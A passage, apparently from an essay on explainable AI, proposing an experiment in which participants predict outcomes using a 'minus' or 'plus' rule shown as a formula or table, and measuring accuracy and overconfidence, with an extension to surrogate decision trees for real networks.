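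Each rule can also take the form of a table with 20 lines, which gives the lowest sufficient A for each value of B. For the minus rule, the table begins with 20, 22 and 24, and for the plus rule with 52, 50 and 48. On these inputs, the table contains the same information as the formula. Researchers could give each participant one of the four explanations at random, tell everyone truthfully that it is right whenever B is 8, and ask for predictions about new cases. Someone who applied the explanation perfectly would get these results:

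| Rule, as a formula or a table | Cases where B is 8 | Cases from all 800 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A − 2 × B is at least 20 | 100% right | 100% right |
| A + 2 × B is at least 52 | 100% right | 50.5% right |

Comparing the two rules in the same format would show the effect of depth, and comparing the two formats of the same rule would show the effect of presentation. The cases where B is 8 serve as a check. If people with the minus rule did better there too, the rules would not be equally easy to use, and the comparison between them would be unfair.

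We already know that the minus rule allows better predictions, but we need an experiment to find out how much of this advantage people get. They might get nearly all of it from the table, which requires no arithmetic, but only while they can see it. A week later, they might remember the formula better. Researchers should therefore test people with and without the explanation in front of them, and ask how sure they are of each prediction. If people with the plus rule got half of their answers wrong but were just as confident as the others, they would be under the illusion that Chromik and colleagues described.

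A similar test is possible for a real network, even though nobody knows its exact rule. Researchers could build many small decision trees that imitate the network, then choose two of the same size that match it equally well on ordinary cases but where one matches it better on unusual cases. They would then ask people to predict the network's output for both kinds of case. Making the trees equally readable would be harder, since one might rely on age and income and the other on something less familiar.
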